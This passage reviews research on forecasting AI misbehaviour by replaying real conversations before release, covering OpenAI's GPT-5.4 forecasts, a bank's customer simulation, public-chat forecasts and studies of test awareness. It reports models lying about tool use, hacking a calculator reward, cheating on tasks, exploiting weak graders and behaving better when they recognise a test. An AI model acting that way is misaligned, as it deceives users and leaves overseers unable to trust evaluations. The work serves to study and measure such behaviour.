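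OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but this is less informative than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

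The formal test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right],$$

averaged over the categories. Lower is better. The table gives the one-sided p-values for whether the simulation beat each simpler forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Version of the comparison | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
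|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Outcome-blinded forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| The same, with errors in the simpler forecasts corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final figure of 0.66 is no evidence that the simulation predicted better overall than assuming nothing would change. Three common or badly predicted behaviours largely decided this result. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more than that gain on false statements of fact and also did worse on calculator hacking. It had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories.

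The 0.047 is weak evidence of an advantage over the difficult prompts, because the team corrected the errors after seeing the results and doesn't treat the corrected test as confirmatory. The forecast from difficult prompts was also easy to beat, because the team converted scores into live rates using a line with two free parameters, fitted to only three earlier models in each category.

The simulation predicted real rates more closely than assuming no change did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense, since a simulation adds its own errors even when rates stay the same. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change.

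### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on openings from its own conversations. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast then splits into two factors:

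$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}}_{\text{changed conversations}}.$$

In the first factor, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. In the second factor, only the source of the openings differs. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

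The largest errors came mostly from the unrealistic environment. With a perfectly realistic one, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

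That is encouraging, because developers can improve their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and the paper acknowledges that changes in conversations may have a larger effect when a model has major new abilities. Rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. This suggests using the most recent conversations, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

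Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

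### Simulating tools and customers

Realism is hardest to achieve for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and changing files. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the results the tools would have returned. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

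They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had to say which of two continuations was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. A stronger model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is better evidence for the forecasts.

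The bank Nubank simulates its customers too. In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), language models play customers asking about their bank cards and also supply the tool results. Across four versions of the bank's support agent, scores from simulated and real conversations were highly correlated, though four versions give only six pairs to compare. The bank used simulation to choose candidates for live trials, and in one trial a model chosen this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human help by 8.82 percentage points. The trial confirms that the chosen model was better, but it can't show whether the simulation had wrongly rejected others.

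### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had each new model rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

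This is a useful result for data that were two or three years old, but it is an average, and errors differed greatly between kinds of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. In the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations in the paper's WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contained little of the long, tool-based work in which such failures arise.

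Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, had also ranked 11 of them, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll point out that this agreement may be weak evidence about rare and dangerous conduct, because both scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. They had no live data from the other companies to check against.

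### How often models recognise a test

Replaying real conversations should also remove most signs of a test. To check this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

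| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate |

The near-100% figures show only that GPT-5.2 can recognise ordinary tests when asked. While working, it thinks much less often about whether it is being tested, according to the other two measures. Most of the few real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

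GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, but a new model continues an older model's and might notice the difference. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 stated that it was in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 2.2 of every 100,000 real ones. These figures don't include suspicions the model didn't state.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

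A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way in tests and in live use. To check, researchers can change how readily the model recognises a test while keeping the task fixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features inside the network that were associated with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and was less likely to mention being tested. Hobbhahn notes that this would be expected if some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Suppressing these features might also have made the model less careful in general, so the experiment doesn't settle how much of the change was due to recognition. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state more broadly that awareness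 of testing has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

In its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for this influence. A judging model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures come from the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. This matters because the figure could be 43% whether the model behaved much better in tests, slightly worse, or better in some and worse in others with no change on average.

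Another forum post from that month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), directly measured how telling a model it is in a benchmark changes its behaviour. On a task that tempts models to cheat, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. It also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on a wider set of such tasks, yet seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much.

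The most direct comparison with live use found a gap in the other direction, with safety tests making models look less safe than they were. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they tested did worse in safety tests than in comparable live situations. The largest gaps were in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

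Live and test situations are never perfectly matched, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment within the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. This might explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and why.
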